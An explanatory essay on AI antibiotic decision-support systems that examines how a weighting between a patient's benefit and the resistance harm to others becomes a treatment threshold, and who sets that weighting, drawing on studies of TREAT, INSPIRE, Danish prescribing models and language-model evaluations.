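# AI that weighs a patient's benefit against antibiotic resistance: who answers for it, and who should set the weighting

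## Antibiotics, resistance and software that recommends treatment

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing. Each course also favours bacteria that can survive the drug, and these can spread to people who never took it. Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to work against them. Researchers have written software to help doctors choose antibiotics since the 1970s, and some newer systems weigh the benefit to the patient against the harm that spreading resistance does to everyone else. This raises the questions of who should decide how much the harm to others counts and who answers for the software's advice.

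Suppose an otherwise healthy 32-year-old woman, who is not pregnant, sees her doctor after two days of mild burning when she urinates. She has no fever or back pain. She may have a bacterial bladder infection or an irritation that will pass by itself, and a dipstick test is inconclusive. The doctor sends a urine sample to the laboratory, and the result will take two or three days. The clinic also has a decision-support system, software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. It recommends giving no antibiotic today and waiting for the laboratory result.

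If she has an infection, waiting means a few more days of discomfort and a small chance of it spreading to her kidneys. If she doesn't, waiting spares her a useless drug and its side effects. It also means one less course of antibiotics acting on bacteria that other people may later catch. Advice like this contains a weighting, which is the rate at which the system trades benefit to the patient against expected harm to others. The weighting exists even if the designers set it at zero or never wrote it down.

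### How antibiotic use selects for resistance

An infection involves millions of bacteria. A few may have a chance mutation that alters the protein the drug attacks, or that gives them a pump to expel the drug from the cell. Others may carry a resistance gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy and pass to one another, sometimes across species. Without the drug, these cells have no advantage and often grow slightly slower than the rest. When the drug kills their competitors, they take over the space and nutrients. The drug can therefore make resistance more common without creating any, because the resistant bacteria are the ones that survive and reproduce.

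Much of an antibiotic swallowed for a bladder infection also reaches the gut, home to *Escherichia coli* (the usual cause of urinary infections) and hundreds of other species that mostly do no harm there. The drug favours resistant strains among these bacteria too, so even a course the patient never needed can promote resistance. Those strains can later infect the patient. Talianu, Fraser-Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, note that resistance often appears when a resistant strain from the patient's own bacteria causes a new infection, rather than through fresh evolution during treatment. Resistant bacteria also spread to other people by touch, through shared surfaces, or in food and water. Using one antibiotic can also select for resistance to an unrelated one, because genes for resistance to both can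 sit on the same plasmid. Howard, Aston and colleagues (2024), in *Antimicrobial learning systems*, mention these shared plasmids as a complication for prediction software.

The pattern also appears across countries. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use with resistance in over 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries. The link was strongest for five of the 16 kinds of bacteria they examined, including *E. coli*. This is consistent with the mechanism, though a comparison of whole countries cannot show the effect of a single prescription.

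The latest full estimate of global deaths from antibiotic resistance is for 2021. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died that year if ordinary drugs had worked on every resistant infection. These are the deaths "attributable" to resistance. They are included in the 4.71 million deaths "associated" with resistance, which would have been avoided if the resistant infections had never happened. The smaller number is arguably more relevant to prescribing, since giving fewer antibiotics mostly changes which bacteria infect people and has less effect on whether they fall ill.

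Both figures come from statistical models that also cover countries with no data, and they may be too low in places. A study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries found that resistance was behind a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than modelling had suggested, according to Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026). Naghavi and colleagues estimate that between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. They forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050 alone. In November 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) was still warning of some 39 million deaths by mid-century, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

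### Treating before the result arrives

To find out which drug will work, a laboratory has to grow the bacteria from the patient's sample, identify them and test them against a range of antibiotics. This takes 48 to 72 hours with conventional methods, according to *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues, 2026). Doctors seldom wait that long with a sick patient, so they usually start treatment before tests show which bacterium is present and which drugs work on it. This is called empirical treatment, and it counts as appropriate if the later tests show that the drug was active against the patient's bacterium.

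For some patients the hurry is justified. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues cite a 20% increase in mortality when appropriate treatment was delayed in severe infections with Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*. Sepsis guidelines call for treatment within an hour once a patient is in septic shock, which means that infection has made the circulation fail. Waiting is a serious option for the woman with mild urinary symptoms because her illness is far less severe.

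Doctors who don't know which bacterium they are treating also tend to choose broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, over narrow-spectrum ones, which act on few. A broad drug is more likely to cover whatever the patient has, but doctors generally hold that it promotes more resistance because it acts on more of the bacteria in the body. It isn't always the better choice for the patient, either. Talianu and colleagues list kidney damage, disruption of the normal gut bacteria and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, among the hazards of overusing broad drugs.

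Prescribing an antibiotic involves several decisions. The doctor decides whether to start one, then which drug to give, at what dose and by what route. Once laboratory results identify the bacterium, someone should decide whether to narrow the treatment to a drug aimed at it. Finally, someone has to stop the treatment. The first decision is made with the least information, and the later ones are easy to neglect because the drug continues if nobody acts. The woman's case is about starting treatment, but much of the avoidable antibiotic use in hospitals comes from not narrowing or stopping it.

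Stewardship means organised efforts to use antibiotics only where they help and to prefer drugs that promote less resistance. Roni (2026), in *Carbapenem-Sparing Antimicrobial Stewardship in Internal Medicine*, describes a small programme on two wards of a university hospital. It mainly targeted carbapenems, very broad antibiotics that hospitals try to save for resistant infections. Doctors could start one at their own discretion, but the pharmacy dispensed it for at most seven days. A pharmacist helped them reassess the treatment on days three and five, and an infection specialist had to review it before it could continue past a week. Median treatment fell from about nine days to six. Readmissions and deaths did not differ noticeably, but the study had only 78 patients, far too few to establish safety.

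Stewardship also requires ranking the drugs. The usual ranking is AWaRe, the WHO's grouping of antibiotics into Access (preferred), Watch (restricted) and Reserve (last resort). Nitrofurantoin, a standard drug for bladder infections, is in Access. Ciprofloxacin, which doctors have also used widely for urinary infections, is in Watch, as are the main carbapenems, and colistin is in Reserve. Doctors can use the grouping to decide which drug to prefer when several would work, but it includes no figure for how much extra risk a patient should accept to stay within Access.

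### Software that reports a probability and software that recommends an action

A decision-support system can report only a probability, or it can also recommend an action. In the woman's case, the first kind would show the chance that she has a bacterial infection and leave the treatment decision to the doctor, while the second would recommend waiting. To turn a probability into a recommendation, somebody has to set the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

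The difference between recommending a treatment and showing only probabilities matters less at the bedside than it might seem. Howard and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against one's own well-founded judgement. Their example is a doctor who suspects sepsis but delays an antibiotic on the software's advice. They think that showing only probabilities reduces this danger without removing it, since a doctor can decide not to treat because of a low probability of sepsis, just as they can because of an instruction. Doctors may also respond differently to a 90% probability of cure with amoxicillin than to a 0.9 probability that the organism is susceptible to it. Howard and colleagues add that software that makes specific recommendations may face more regulatory barriers as a medical device, which gives developers a reason to show only probabilities.

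Some systems both estimate a patient's risk of a resistant infection and recommend treatment. The *INSPIRE-ASP UTI Trial* randomised 59 hospitals to routine stewardship or to a computer prompt for patients admitted with urinary infections. The prompt appeared when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug. It displayed the patient's estimated risk of infection with a multidrug-resistant organism and, if the risk was below 10%, recommended a standard-spectrum drug instead. The estimate came from data on 140 hospitals. Patient data alone could not determine the 10% threshold, because setting it also requires a judgement about how bad it is to undertreat a resistant infection compared with using an extended-spectrum drug unnecessarily.

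### How far such tools are in use in 2026

Software that learns from data to recommend antibiotics has not got very far into clinical use. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues searched four databases in June 2026 for studies of AI systems that guide antibiotic treatment in hospitalised adults. Ten studies qualified, and clinicians used the system to treat real patients in only three of them.

The largest of the three studies examined ePNa, a pneumonia tool in the emergency departments of 16 American community hospitals. It covered 6,848 patients, and the adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower after the tool's introduction. But much of ePNa is a conventional guideline engine, and doctors used it in only two thirds of eligible cases. A randomised trial in Taiwan tested software that predicts resistance in *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, a bacterium that mostly infects hospital patients,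 a day before the usual tests do. Across 1,600 infections, 11.5% of patients died within 14 days with the software and 15.1% without it. The study of the third system, also Taiwanese, covered 252 patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. Those with the methicillin-resistant form went home sooner after the system's introduction, but the study was a before-and-after comparison with no concurrent control group.

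The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for mortality and very low for all other outcomes. One reviewer, Gómez de la Torre, is also the lead author of two of the ten studies, though not of the three above. The reviewers did not look for resistance in other patients, and the closest outcome they included was how broad the chosen drugs were. So even the deployed systems offer little evidence about the harm that recommendations meant to limit resistance are supposed to prevent.

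The three-in-ten figure is a share of published studies, so it is a poor guide to how many hospitals use such tools. The count omits the INSPIRE prompts, which ran at a larger scale than any of the three. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (2026) describes four INSPIRE trials, two involving 59 hospitals and two involving 92. The review also left out care outside hospital, where a patient like the woman with urinary symptoms would normally be treated. Still, other reviewers had a similar impression. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* (Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 hospital studies, most of them retrospective, and found no randomised trials. Talianu and colleagues concluded that such systems "have largely failed to integrate into clinical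 settings", and blamed narrowly defined tasks and a poor fit with how clinicians work.

Scattered records are probably part of the problem. Predicting resistance depends on the patient's past test results and past antibiotics, but *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing* (Schneider, 2026) found that in the United Kingdom these are often held in separate electronic systems. Only four of the studies in that review dealt specifically with antibiotics, so nobody knows how much harm this separation does.

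For urinary infections, the typical study is a simulation on old records. In one that Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues describe, researchers applied a model to 15,806 uncomplicated cases from Boston. The model's choices would have covered the patient's bacterium in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.1% for the doctors' choices, and 48% of the ciprofloxacin prescriptions could have been for a narrower drug. This model helps choose a drug for someone who has an infection, whereas the system in the opening case addresses the earlier question of whether to treat at all yet. It does so in ordinary outpatient care, which goes beyond the uses these reviews document.

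General-purpose language models may also come to advise on antibiotics, though none of the ten studies tested one. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, reports that 1,028 people at a European university hospital used an assistant inside the patient record system over five months, mostly to find and summarise information. A doctor with such an assistant could also ask it whether to prescribe an antibiotic, whether or not anyone had evaluated it for that.

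### The patient in the room and the patients who come later

Doctors had to weigh the patient in front of them against later ones long before any software recommended treatment. Wojcik, Ring and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the complexities of antibiotic prescribing behaviour in acute hospitals*, combined 13 interview studies covering 336 hospital doctors in seven countries. The doctors knew that overprescribing feeds resistance, and most thought resistance serious. But they tended to put the current patient first, because that patient was ill now and perhaps the family wanted something done, whereas resistance seemed distant and few doctors connected it with their own prescriptions. They considered some overuse acceptable to keep the current patient safe. Specialists in infectious disease and microbiology were the exception.

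Fear was a major reason doctors prescribed antibiotics. A missed infection can kill the patient, and it can also bring the doctor a complaint, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Junior doctors said colleagues treated them as incompetent when they decided against an antibiotic, and doctors were rarely praised for holding back. Many never learned how their patients had fared, so they had little chance to find out when it would have been safe not to prescribe. One interviewee said prescribing showed that "at least something has been done".

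The interviews come from papers published between 2008 and 2017, all from countries with developed health systems. The synthesis excluded general practitioners, who would be the ones to see the woman with mild urinary symptoms. Fewer of their patients are in immediate danger, which should make waiting easier, but a general practitioner who sends a patient home cannot check on her that night and change the plan.

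## How a weighting becomes a treatment threshold

A system's treatment threshold is the probability of treatable infection above which it recommends an antibiotic. Suppose the software gives the woman with mild urinary symptoms a 12% chance of having an infection the drug would treat. Whether 12% exceeds the threshold depends on how much treatment would help her, how much the drug might harm her or other people, and how heavily the system counts the harm to others.

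### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that she has a treatable infection, and *B* the benefit to her of treating it today instead of when the laboratory result arrives. She gets that benefit only if she has the infection, so the expected benefit of prescribing is *p* × *B*. The costs come with every course, infection or no infection. Let *c* be the expected harm to her from side effects and *E* the expected harm to other people from the resistance that the course promotes. The weighting, *w*, is how much a unit of harm to others counts compared with a unit of harm to her. Prescribing is worthwhile when

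*pB* > *c* + *wE*

Dividing both sides by *B* gives the probability at which treatment starts to be worthwhile:

treatment threshold = (*c* + *wE*) / *B*

With *w* = 0, only the side effects count against the drug. With *w* = 1, harm to a stranger counts as much as the same harm to the patient, and with *w* = 2 it counts double. The harms and benefits can be added only if they are all measured on one scale, such as days of illness or money.

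The table uses invented figures, with *c* = 0.5 and *E* = 1 throughout.

| Weighting (*w*) | Threshold in mild illness (*B* = 10) | Threshold in severe illness (*B* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5% |

With a 12% chance of infection, the woman gets an antibiotic if the weighting is 0 and waits if it is 1 or 2. A severely ill patient with the same chance gets one at all three weightings. Raising the weighting from 0 to 2 multiplies the threshold by five in both columns, but the change matters more in mild illness. There it alters the advice for everyone whose chance of infection is between 5% and 25%, which could easily be a large share of the people with vague symptoms. In severe illness it alters the advice only between 0.5% and 2.5%, and a doctor who suspects a severe infection will seldom put the chance that low.

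The weighting, *w*, and the harm to others, *E*, enter the formula only as a product. Doubling the estimate of *E* therefore gives the same thresholds as doubling *w*, and someone who sees only the recommendations can't tell which was doubled. This is awkward because *E* is supposed to be a fact about bacteria, though a very hard one to estimate, while *w* is a value judgement.

The same rule covers the choice between a narrow drug and a broad one. Here *p* is the chance that the narrow drug won't work, *B* is the benefit of having the right drug from the first day, and *c* and *E* are the extra harms of the broad drug. By the formula, the 10% threshold in the INSPIRE prompts implies that the extra harms of one extended-spectrum course are a tenth as large as the benefit of covering a resistant infection, whether or not anyone at INSPIRE intended that weighting.

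### Reading a price off a threshold

Rearranging the formula gives *wE* = (threshold × *B*) − *c*. Anyone who picks a threshold by clinical instinct has therefore implicitly put a value on resistance, which someone else can calculate. Oonsivilai, Mo and colleagues (2018) give an example from a children's hospital in Siem Reap, Cambodia, in *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*. They trained software on records of 243 children with bacteria in the blood. The software used 35 facts about each child, such as age, weight and days since admission, to predict whether the infection would resist ceftriaxone, the drug the hospital most often started with. Children above a certain predicted risk would get a second-line drug instead, typically a carbapenem.

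Oonsivilai and colleagues wanted to set that threshold by adding up the dollar costs of each kind of mistake, converting lost years of healthy life into money at a conventional rate. They could estimate the cost of drugs, longer hospital stays and deaths, but not the cost of future resistance. They instead proposed choosing a threshold on clinical judgement and calculating the willingness to pay it implied. A threshold of 21% implied a willingness to pay US$200 to avoid one unnecessary course of a carbapenem. Two other systems, TREAT and the Liverpool algorithm, start from an explicit value for resistance.

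That US$200 roughly corresponds to *wE*, and the calculation does not separate *w* from *E*. It also applies only to unnecessary courses, although a carbapenem that saves a child's life selects for resistance too. The study cites an estimate that each standard unit of a carbapenem causes US$0.80 of resistance costs in Thailand and US$1.50 in the United States, which comes to US$24 or US$45 for a course of 30 units. Oonsivilai and colleagues point out that this estimate leaves out the possible loss of a last-line drug, which might explain part of the gap with US$200. The 21% may also have been too high.

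The study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the software, because the researchers held back only 48 infections for testing. At the 21% threshold, the software caught all 15 that resisted ceftriaxone, but 14 of the other 33 children would have received a carbapenem needlessly. With only 15 resistant infections, catching all of them is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of one in five.

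The predicted probabilities were also too extreme, or overconfident, and two standard corrections failed to fix this. A threshold derived from the weighting is reliable only if a predicted 21% risk is really 21%. If children with a predicted risk of 15% actually have resistant infections 25% of the time, the system will leave them on ceftriaxone even though they should get the broader drug under its own weighting. Inaccurate probabilities can therefore change the effective weighting even if no one changes *w*.

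### Thresholds chosen for accuracy

Developers who choose the threshold that gives the most correct predictions, without deciding how bad each kind of error is, still treat a missed infection and a needless prescription as equally bad, because each counts as one error. If the predicted probabilities are reliable, that threshold is 50%, which the economists Ribers and Ullrich (2019) describe in *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* as the typical setting in machine learning.

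In the invented example, a 50% threshold requires a weighting of 4.5 for mild illness and 49.5 for severe illness. At 49.5, the system would count harm to a stranger almost fifty times as heavily as harm to the patient, which hardly anyone would choose on purpose. The two mistakes do different amounts of harm, which is also why Oonsivilai and colleagues reject accuracy as a way of setting the threshold.

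Other statistical targets have the same problem in a less obvious form. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) is a set of models that predict resistance before culture results arrive. Its developers explored two cutoffs. The first was for narrowing treatment, and required at least 95% of predictions of susceptibility to be right. The second flagged resistant bacteria for broader treatment, and could flag no more than 20% of susceptible ones. Seventeen of the 23 models could meet both targets. For ceftriaxone in urine samples from hospital inpatients, the first cutoff would have allowed narrowing in 55% of susceptible cases, and the second would have caught 60% of resistant ones.

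A 95% target accepts that up to one narrowed prescription in 20 will fail. This might be reasonable for a bladder infection, but the developers applied the same target to blood cultures, where a failure can be fatal. If *B* rises while the acceptable failure rate stays the same, the implied weight on resistance rises too. The target was harder to meet in blood, where only 11% of susceptible cases qualified for narrowing with ceftriaxone. The developers call these cutoffs candidates for further testing because they set and evaluated them on the same data, but the choice of 95% and 20% still determines how much risk patients bear.

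### Improving prescribing without choosing a weighting

Prescribing can sometimes be improved without agreeing on a weighting. Ribers and Ullrich studied about 95,600 consultations in Denmark between 2010 and 2012 in which a general practitioner suspected a urinary infection and sent a sample to the laboratory. In their model, a patient with a bacterial infection who has to wait for the result bears a sickness cost, *a*, and every prescription has a social cost, *b*, because it promotes resistance. Prescribing at once is worthwhile when *p* × *a* is greater than *b*, so the threshold is *b*/*a*. This is the earlier formula with *a* in place of *B*, *b* in place of *wE*, and the side effects left out.

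The two economists didn't know which values of *a* and *b* a policymaker would want, but using fewer antibiotics while treating just as many infections is an improvement for any positive values. So they looked for a rule that would do this. Software estimated each patient's risk from medical and administrative records. Patients below a lower cutoff would wait for the laboratory result, patients above a higher one would get an antibiotic at once, and the doctor would decide about everyone in between. With the cutoffs set to keep the number of treated infections the same, prescriptions would have fallen by 7.4%. Alternatively, the rule could have kept prescriptions about the same and treated 6.4% more infections. These figures were calculated from old records and cover only patients whose doctor ordered a test, about 15% of first consultations for urinary infections.

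The rule didn't work without the doctor's part. When Ribers and Ullrich let the software decide for every patient, no single cutoff reduced prescriptions without also leaving more infections untreated. The doctors knew things from the consultation that the records didn't contain.

I find no trick in the arithmetic, but holding the number of treated infections fixed is less neutral than it sounds.

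The fixed number of treated infections comes from what Danish doctors were already doing, so the rule inherits whatever weighting was behind their decisions. Although the total stays the same, some infected people who would have had an antibiotic that day now wait, and others get one sooner. These changes balance out only if an untreated infection does about the same harm to every patient. Ribers and Ullrich checked the most obvious exception, pregnant women, who made up 28% of the patients and for whom a urinary infection is more dangerous. With their prescriptions left unchanged, the rule still cut prescribing by 6.8%, only slightly less than before. Any further cut would leave more infections untreated, and somebody would then have to choose *b*/*a*.

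### The weighting in doctors' own decisions

Doctors act on a weighting too, and Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, tried to measure it. They compared prescriptions at 194 Danish clinics with the laboratory results that came back days later. A clinic that rarely prescribes to uninfected patients but leaves many infected ones waiting behaves as if it gives resistance a high weight, while the opposite pattern suggests a low one. A clinic can also make more of both mistakes because it is worse at diagnosis, so the model estimates skill separately.

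On average, clinics behaved as if the harm to society from one prescription was 0.56 of the benefit of treating one infection promptly, so the average clinic prescribed once it thought an infection was more than 56% likely. This threshold varied widely between clinics, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A patient with a 50% chance of infection would get an antibiotic at a clinic one standard deviation below the average, where the threshold is 43%, but would have to wait at a clinic one standard deviation above it, where it is 69%.

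These figures probably overstate how much the doctors cared about other people. The model has no separate term for side effects, so when doctors were reluctant to prescribe because the drug might harm the patient, it counts that reluctance as part of the social cost. It also assumes that doctors judge their own diagnostic skill correctly.

The 2020 paper then compared three policies. Showing doctors the software's prediction cut prescriptions by 25%, but 13% fewer infections got prompt treatment. Making doctors put more weight on resistance, until prescriptions fell by the same amount, meant that 20% fewer infections got prompt treatment. Redistributing prescriptions while holding the number of treated infections fixed cut prescriptions by only 10%. The redistribution was an improvement at every weight on resistance. Once that weight reached about the clinics' own average, though, policies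 that left the decision to doctors produced larger gains than the redistribution. The choice of policy therefore depends on the weight given to resistance, even though the redistribution was meant to avoid choosing one.

### A range of policies for a range of weightings

Another approach is to calculate the best policy for many weightings and let someone else choose. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) did this with the Boston records of uncomplicated urinary infections mentioned earlier. The software chose among two first-line drugs, including nitrofurantoin, and two broader second-line drugs, including ciprofloxacin. The laboratory had tested each sample against all four drugs, so the researchers could check every choice, including those no doctor had made.

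In two of their three methods, each choice earns a reward:

reward = *ω* × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − *ω*) × (1 if the drug is first-line)

The preference weight, *ω*, runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on the patient. A second-line drug is chosen only if its chance of working exceeds that of a first-line drug by more than (1 − *ω*)/*ω*. That margin is about 9 percentage points at *ω* = 0.92 and about 14 at 0.88. At 0.5 or below, a second-line drug is never chosen. The remaining method uses a separate cutoff for each drug, and Boominathan and colleagues note that any set of cutoffs also implicitly fixes a trade-off.

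Doctors gave 11.9% of the women in the test data a drug that didn't work on their infection, and gave 33.6% a second-line drug. One of the learned policies would have reduced these figures to 9.0% and 28.2%, and another to 10.8% and 1.0%. Each policy would have improved on the doctors' choices on both measures, so the case for either over past practice doesn't depend on the weighting.

The choice between the two policies depends on whether avoiding second-line prescriptions is worth having more women start on a drug that doesn't work. For every 1,000 women, the second policy avoids 272 more second-line prescriptions, but 18 more women start on an ineffective drug. That is about 15 second-line courses avoided for each extra failure. More data would make these numbers more precise but wouldn't show whether the exchange is a good one. A comparison policy of always picking the drug most likely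 to work led to second-line drugs almost every time, so ignoring resistance altogether isn't a neutral default either.

The reward is a crude proxy for harm to others. It applies the same penalty to every second-line prescription and none to first-line prescriptions, although first-line drugs promote resistance too.

### A weighting inside a reward function

The methods so far consider each patient separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) instead simulates 200 patients over 30 days, with resistant bacteria spreading between them. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that score higher. The score adds points for clearing bacteria and subtracts points for resistance, cost and adverse effects, each multiplied by a weight.

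Lee and Liu gave half the simulated prescribers a weight of 1.9 on treatment and 1.8 on resistance. A "conservative" 30% had weights of 1.8 and 2.0, and an "aggressive" 20% had 2.0 and 0.2. The software learned a single policy from all three groups and had no information about which prescriber it was advising, so the policy blends the three weightings and matches none of them.

The labelled weights are also a poor guide to what most affects the score, and Lee and Liu caution against reading them as a ranking. The software loses 80 points, before weighting, whenever it gives the broadest drug to a mildly ill patient, and gains 15 for giving it to a severely ill one. Under the published formula, the resistance penalty for one patient on one day can't exceed 8.4 points, even if every bacterium on the ward is resistant. The 80-point penalty may therefore explain much of the software's restraint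 in mild illness. That penalty is part of the treatment term, so an auditor who looked only at the weight labelled "resistance" would miss it.

Under the trained policy, the average resistant share of patients' bacteria ended at 48%, compared with 63% under random prescribing, and 48% of infected patients recovered by the model's definition, compared with 33%. The policy achieved this even while choosing the broadest drug more often than random prescribing did. When Lee and Liu trained further versions with different resistance penalties, the version with the highest penalty ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the others. They tentatively suggest that severe infections lasted longer without the strongest drug and so had more time to spread.

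If that is right, *E* doesn't always count against treating, because leaving an infection untreated can harm other people too. The evidence is weak, though, because the parameters were rough starting values that nobody had fitted to a real hospital, and each penalty setting had only one training run.

### Language models with no declared weighting

Someone can find the threshold or the reward in all these systems, but a general-purpose language model has no such number to inspect. The model has learned from guidelines, papers and web pages that reflect many different weightings, and its advice on antibiotics comes from that mixture.

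The most detailed recent comparison is *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a summary of local resistance and the records of 493 patients admitted to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024, then asked what it would prescribe in the first 24 hours. It recommended drugs from three closely watched broad-spectrum groups for 39.6% of patients, while the doctors had used them for 58.6%. In the 158 cases where laboratory results allowed a check, the model's choice was active against the bacteria in 110 and the doctors' in 97.

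GPT-5.2 may put more weight on resistance than the doctors did, but it could equally have estimated the risk of resistant bacteria differently, or lacked signs of severe illness that the doctors saw at the bedside and didn't record. Its advice to give no antibiotic in five cases is also hard to interpret. The study included only patients who had received antibiotics, so it couldn't show whether the model would have treated patients whom doctors had left untreated.

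Antonie and colleagues built their own weighting into the scoring. They gave two penalty points for a carbapenem without a documented justification, and one point each for unjustified drugs against *Pseudomonas* or methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. They say this isn't a validated scale of harm. It has no penalty for treating too little, so a model that never recommended an antibiotic would get a perfect score.

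Other tests mostly measure agreement with experts or guidelines. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, found 12 studies of stewardship tasks, in which agreement between models and specialists averaged about 50%. In one study of 44 real patients, 16% of GPT-4's recommendations were potentially harmful, some because the drug wouldn't have worked. *Comparing large language models for antibiotic prescribing in different clinical scenarios* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to recommend courses that were too long. That could reflect a low implicit weighting on resistance, or just a mistake about how long treatment takes.

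Each country's national guidelines reflect its own view of which drugs to hold back. *GP or ChatGPT?* tested six models on invented cases against the guidelines of Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Norway. According to the review *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*, the models were good at deciding whether to prescribe but followed the guidelines less reliably on which drug to use, and they had particular trouble citing Norway's correctly. A doctor in Oslo could therefore get advice that reflects another country's weighting without being told so.

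Researchers could measure a language model's threshold by giving it the same case many times, changing only the stated probability of infection, and noting where the advice switches from waiting to treating. Repeating this for mild and severe illness would show whether the threshold falls as the benefit of treatment rises, as the formula requires. The result would hold only for that version of the model and that wording of the question. A hospital that moved to a newer model could get a different weighting without anyone deciding to change it.

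## Three systems that value resistance, and where their values came from

Researchers can only infer a language model's weighting from its answers. Three other systems are more transparent, so readers can examine what each counts as harm to others and who decided how much that harm matters. TREAT, tested in a trial published in 2006, gave each drug penalties for several kinds of resistance, and its developers set the size of those penalties. The Liverpool algorithm, published in January 2026, takes its weights from 49 prescribers in the United Kingdom who ranked hypothetical drugs. The INSPIRE prompts have no term for resistance, only a 10% cutoff that an expert panel recommended.

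### TREAT's survival benefit and ecological costs

TREAT advised hospital doctors on patients with a suspected bacterial infection. It estimated how likely an infection was, which bacteria might be causing it and which drugs would work on them. It then compared the benefits and costs of the possible treatments, including giving no antibiotic.

The main benefit was survival. Patients with a severe infection are more likely to die within 30 days if their first drug doesn't work. The credit a drug received therefore depended on how likely it was to be active and how much an active drug would improve that patient's chance of surviving. The same drug could be worth far more to someone in septic shock than to someone who would recover anyway.

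TREAT's developers called three of its costs ecological. The first was later failure of the drug in the same patient, who may go on carrying resistant bacteria. The second was lost efficacy in the department, because each course makes the drug slightly less likely to work for other patients there. The third was a penalty for using last-resort drugs, to keep them in reserve.

Only some of this is harm to other people. Later failure harms the patient who took the drug, so it belongs with the side effects, *c*, in the threshold formula, and a doctor who cared only about that patient should still count it. The department cost falls on others, but it leaves out anyone who catches the bacteria after the patient goes home. The last-resort penalty is harder to classify because it can represent a real harm that the other costs omit, the loss of a drug with no replacement, or express a policy of holding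 certain drugs back. Two people who agreed on all the facts about resistance might still set it differently.

Keeping the costs separate makes the system easier to challenge. A hospital that thought TREAT undervalued other patients could argue for a higher department cost without touching the estimate of the patient's own future risk. In practice, the hospital would have had to ask the developers to change it. In *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) point out that TREAT's probabilities could change from place to place, while the relative importance of mortality and ecological impact stayed fixed in the code. They were presenting the Liverpool algorithm as an alternative, but the criticism seems fair.

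### What the tests of TREAT found

Paul and colleagues (2006) reported two studies in *Improving empirical antibiotic treatment using TREAT*, published in the *Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy*. The first compared TREAT's advice with doctors' prescriptions for a cohort of 1,203 patients. When tests later identified the bacterium, TREAT's choice was appropriate in 70% of cases and the doctors' in 57%. TREAT advised no antibiotic for 23% of patients and doctors gave none to 19%, a difference of about 50 people. Covering more infections while treating fewer patients is an improvement at almost any weighting, as long as the extra people left untreated didn't need treatment.

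That comparison did not affect patients' treatment. The second study, a randomised trial with 2,326 patients, tested what happened when doctors could see TREAT's advice and were free to ignore it. It randomised whole wards because a doctor who has seen the advice for one patient may treat the next one differently. Treatment was appropriate for 73% of patients on the TREAT wards and 64% on the others.

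Patients on the same ward share doctors and local bacteria, so their results tend to be similar. A trial of whole wards therefore provides less information than its number of patients suggests. After adjusting for this, the odds of appropriate treatment were 1.48 times as high with TREAT (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.29). Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect, though most of the interval lies on the side of improvement. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, later described the improvement as significant, a stronger claim than the adjusted interval supports. They also report shorter hospital stays and less use of broad-spectrum drugs.

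Deaths did not differ between the two groups of wards. The trial was too small to show a difference in deaths within a month, as the 2013 follow-up acknowledges, so this is weak evidence against a benefit. But the trial also did not confirm the largest claim built into TREAT's score, that the system's choices would save lives.

### Installed, then abandoned

Two Israeli hospitals later put TREAT into routine use, Beilinson in 2015 and Rambam in 2017. In *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions*, Leibovici, Paul and colleagues compared 1,735 patients from before the installation with 5,930 from after it at Beilinson, and 492 with 302 at Rambam. They report that appropriate treatment improved by 24% to 51%, that the fatality rate fell by 12%, and that doctors moved from broad drugs towards narrow ones. Over the same period, doctors consulted TREAT less and less,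 until they had almost stopped using it and the system closed down.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. If hardly anyone was using TREAT by the end, other changes at the hospitals probably explain some of the improvement, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from TREAT's. Leibovici and Paul had also worked on the earlier trial, so they were not evaluating the system as outsiders.

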